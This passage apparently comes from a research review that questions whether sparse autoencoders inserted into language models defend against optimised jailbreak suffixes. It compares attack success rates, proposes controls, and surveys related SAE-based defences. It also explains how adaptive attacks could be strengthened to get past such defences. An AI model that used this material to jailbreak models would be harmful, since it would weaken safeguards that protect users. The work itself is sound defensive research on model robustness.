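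The search was also unfinished after 500 steps, at least in Llama. When Saiyed and colleagues extended it to 1,500 steps on a sample of 50 requests, suffixes made for the SAE version of Llama succeeded on the unaltered model 64 per cent of the time, up from 24 per cent. The researchers conclude that longer optimisation does not easily overcome the defence, because suffixes made for the unaltered models became no more successful against the SAE versions. But there is little reason to expect that optimising a suffix for longer on the unaltered model will make it transfer better to the SAE version. A better test would run the longer search against the SAE version itself and average the gradients over many nearby activations, as Tramèr and colleagues did for k-winners-take-all.

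A harder search can't be the whole explanation, however. Suffixes made for the SAE version of Llama 3.3 70B succeeded only 5.5 per cent of the time on that version, but 42.7 per cent of the time on the unaltered model, almost as often as suffixes made for the unaltered model. The search had therefore found effective suffixes, but the SAE version still didn't give harmful answers to most of them.

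### Damage to the model

The SAE version may give fewer harmful answers because it gives worse answers in general. An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, and its errors affect all later layers. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the SAEs used here for the Gemma models, measured how much worse a model predicts text when an SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. Predictions worsened more with sparser codes, and more with SAEs on the residual stream than with those on the output of a single attention or MLP layer. The sparsity experiment therefore varied both the number of active latents and the damage to the model.

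Estimates of the damage to predictions vary. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that a Gemma Scope SAE raised the prediction loss of Gemma 2 2B by 0.86, and that of its chat version by 0.89. If the unit is nats, as is usual, the probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 2.4 on average (geometric mean). *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that Gemma Scope SAEs largely preserved the predictions of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, as measured by "loss recovered".

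The two results differ less than they appear to, because loss recovered is usually measured relative to the increase in loss from deleting the activations. If deletion raised the loss by 10 and the SAE raised it by 0.86, the SAE would have recovered 91 per cent. An SAE can also severely impair a model on unfamiliar inputs. In *Line of Sight* (2025), a vision-language model with an SAE applied at every token position fell to near chance on multiple-choice questions and failed to give coherent answers. It lost little accuracy when the SAE was applied only to image tokens.

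Saiyed and colleagues' black-box tests hint at such damage. They used three sets of ready-made jailbreak prompts and judged the answers in three ways. A classifier from HarmBench, the benchmark that supplied the harmful requests, labelled 23.2 per cent of answers harmful without the SAE and 16.0 per cent with it. With a second classifier, WildGuard, the figures were 44.8 and 41.4 per cent. The third method counted every answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, which gave 96.0 and 96.9 per cent. So the SAE didn't make the models refuse more often, but their answers may have become less harmful, as one would expect if they had become less competent. The confidence intervals overlap on all three measures, so this is only suggestive.

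In the layer experiments, the researchers judged side effects by how often the model complied with harmful requests that had no suffix. This doesn't show whether the model can still answer ordinary questions, and standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following would help to show that. The researchers discuss how their method compares with other defences, but they didn't run those defences on the same models.

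The SAE might also lose specific information instead of degrading the model generally. According to *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, SAEs trained on web text did not sparsely reconstruct the direction that controls refusal in a small Qwen chat model, while SAEs trained on chat data did better. Losing that direction should make a model more compliant. This may have happened in Llama 3.1 8B, where compliance without a suffix rose from 18.8 to 26.1 per cent, but it fell in the other five models.

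### Noise of equal size

A suffix tuned to one model may stop working after almost any disturbance to the activations. Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, defend models by adding random noise to the numerical representations of the input tokens and combining the results as the model generates each token. Saiyed and colleagues cite a result in which this method cut GCG's success rate on another model, Vicuna, from 94 per cent to zero. Noise alone can apparently stop the attack, so the SAE's reconstruction error might too, whether or not the code is sparse.

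How harmful SAE reconstruction error appears depends on the noise it is compared with. In GPT-2, wesg (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, replaced residual-stream activations with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, attributed much of this gap to the choice of random points, which ignored that activations vary far more in some directions than in others. At layer 6, noise with the same covariance as real activations had about the same effect as the SAE error, though results varied at other layers.

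Lee and Heimersheim also found that small disturbances barely affected the output, but that the effect grew steadily once disturbances passed a certain size. For standard SAEs, errors from a sparser SAE disrupted the output more than equally large errors from a less sparse one. Sparser SAEs also tend to make larger errors. Such errors could produce the trend in Gemma 2 9B without any bottleneck.

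### Controls that could separate the explanations

Saiyed and colleagues attacked each version of the model separately, used a second attack, varied sparsity and depth, and extended the search. These controls are useful, but none separates the effect of the code's sparsity from the effect of its inaccuracy.

A good first control would be to add noise to the model's activations with the same size and covariance as the sparse autoencoder (SAE)'s error. The noise should be fixed for each request so that an attacker can adapt to it, as with the SAE. If the model with noise resisted adaptive attacks as well as the model with the SAE, sparsity would not be needed to explain the result.

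Researchers could run another test with existing SAEs. Gemma Scope includes SAEs with six widths, from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layer used in the sparsity experiment. Wider SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately at the same L0, so researchers could vary the reconstruction error at a fixed L0, then vary L0 at a fixed error. Attack success should change with L0 if the protection comes from a bottleneck, and with the error if it comes from lost information, general damage or noise.

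*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests a way to reduce the damage while keeping the code sparse. In several models, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents on a few tokens with extremely large activations. Letting the activations' main component bypass the SAE improved the reconstruction of the rest. If the same change removed most of the protection against jailbreaks, damage would be the more likely explanation for that protection.

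Another useful test would be to replace the learned dictionary with a random one, matched as closely as possible for L0 and reconstruction error. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that, on synthetic data, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features while explaining about 71 per cent of the variance. So an SAE could disrupt attacks even if most of its latents don't correspond to real features.

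### Stable answers from unstable latents

Li and colleagues found that changing one token could replace most of an SAE's active latents. An SAE may still make a model more robust, because later layers receive the reconstruction, not the list of active latents. With the three atoms used earlier, the codes (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1) share no active latents, yet both decode to (0.6, 0.8). Even if the reconstruction changes, the model may still refuse. A jailbreak also has to produce a particular kind of answer, whereas Li and colleagues' untargeted attack only had to disrupt the code. The instability could help the defence by disrupting the effect of a suffix made for the unaltered model.

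Passing activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would help an adaptive attacker too. Li and colleagues could also switch off chosen latents, so the sparse code doesn't seem to constrain an attacker much. The model in their experiments never used the SAE's output. If it did, changes to the latents could affect every later layer. Even if the SAE made the model's answers more stable, its latents would be no more reliable for monitoring.

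### Defences that use an SAE without a bottleneck

No independent replication of Saiyed and colleagues' experiment appears to have been published. Related work does show that an SAE can help defend a model without restricting what passes through it. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, identified latents that change when a jailbreak surrounds an otherwise identical request. Their defence shifts those latents by a fixed amount αΔ, decodes the result, and adds back the SAE's error, h − ĥ:

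W_dec(z + αΔ) + b_dec + (h − ĥ) = h + αW_decΔ

This defence adds a fixed vector to the original activation, so the model keeps the information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The SAE helps by identifying which features to change. On four models, the defence balanced safety and usefulness better than a vector computed directly from the dense activations, especially against unfamiliar types of attack. Latent adversarial training, which trains the model against perturbations of its own activations, reached higher peak safety on three of the four models.

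Assogba and colleagues also measured the effects on other abilities. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and problem-solving, barely changed, but instruction-following declined roughly in line with the gain in safety. A model that follows instructions less well may be harder to jailbreak for that reason alone, and Saiyed and colleagues' results don't rule this out. Performance fell more broadly in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, where amplifying latents associated with refusal helped the model resist more jailbreaks but lowered its scores on several benchmarks, even with safe inputs.

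Training can avoid much of this loss in performance. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used SAE codes from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B to help fine-tune the layers before it. Compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 46 to 7 per cent, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.09 per cent. However, the training and test prompts came from a random split of one collection, so the results don't show how well the model would resist new attacks designed against it.

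### Models trained to be sparse

Building sparsity into a model during training avoids the errors introduced by adding a sparse autoencoder later. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) removed 80 per cent of the weights from image classifiers and found that they were more accurate than dense classifiers at nearly every attack strength. It chose which weights to remove based on how strongly they responded to differences between types of image, so sparsity alone may not explain the gain.

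There is some evidence for the reverse link, that training a model to be robust makes its activations easier to code sparsely. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared SAEs of the same size and sparsity on a standard transformer and an adversarially trained one. The reconstruction error was 2.65 per cent lower for the adversarially trained model. This agrees with Gorton and Lewis's result for image classifiers, but the difference is small, and it doesn't show that forcing activations through a sparse code would make a model robust.

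Language models with sparse weights could provide a cleaner test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that such models perform simple tasks with circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with comparable prediction loss. It also found that sparser weights make residual-stream activations sparser. Researchers could take a sparse model and a dense model that predict text about equally well, give both the same safety training, and attack them. Any difference in robustness would then be less likely to come from general damage to the model.
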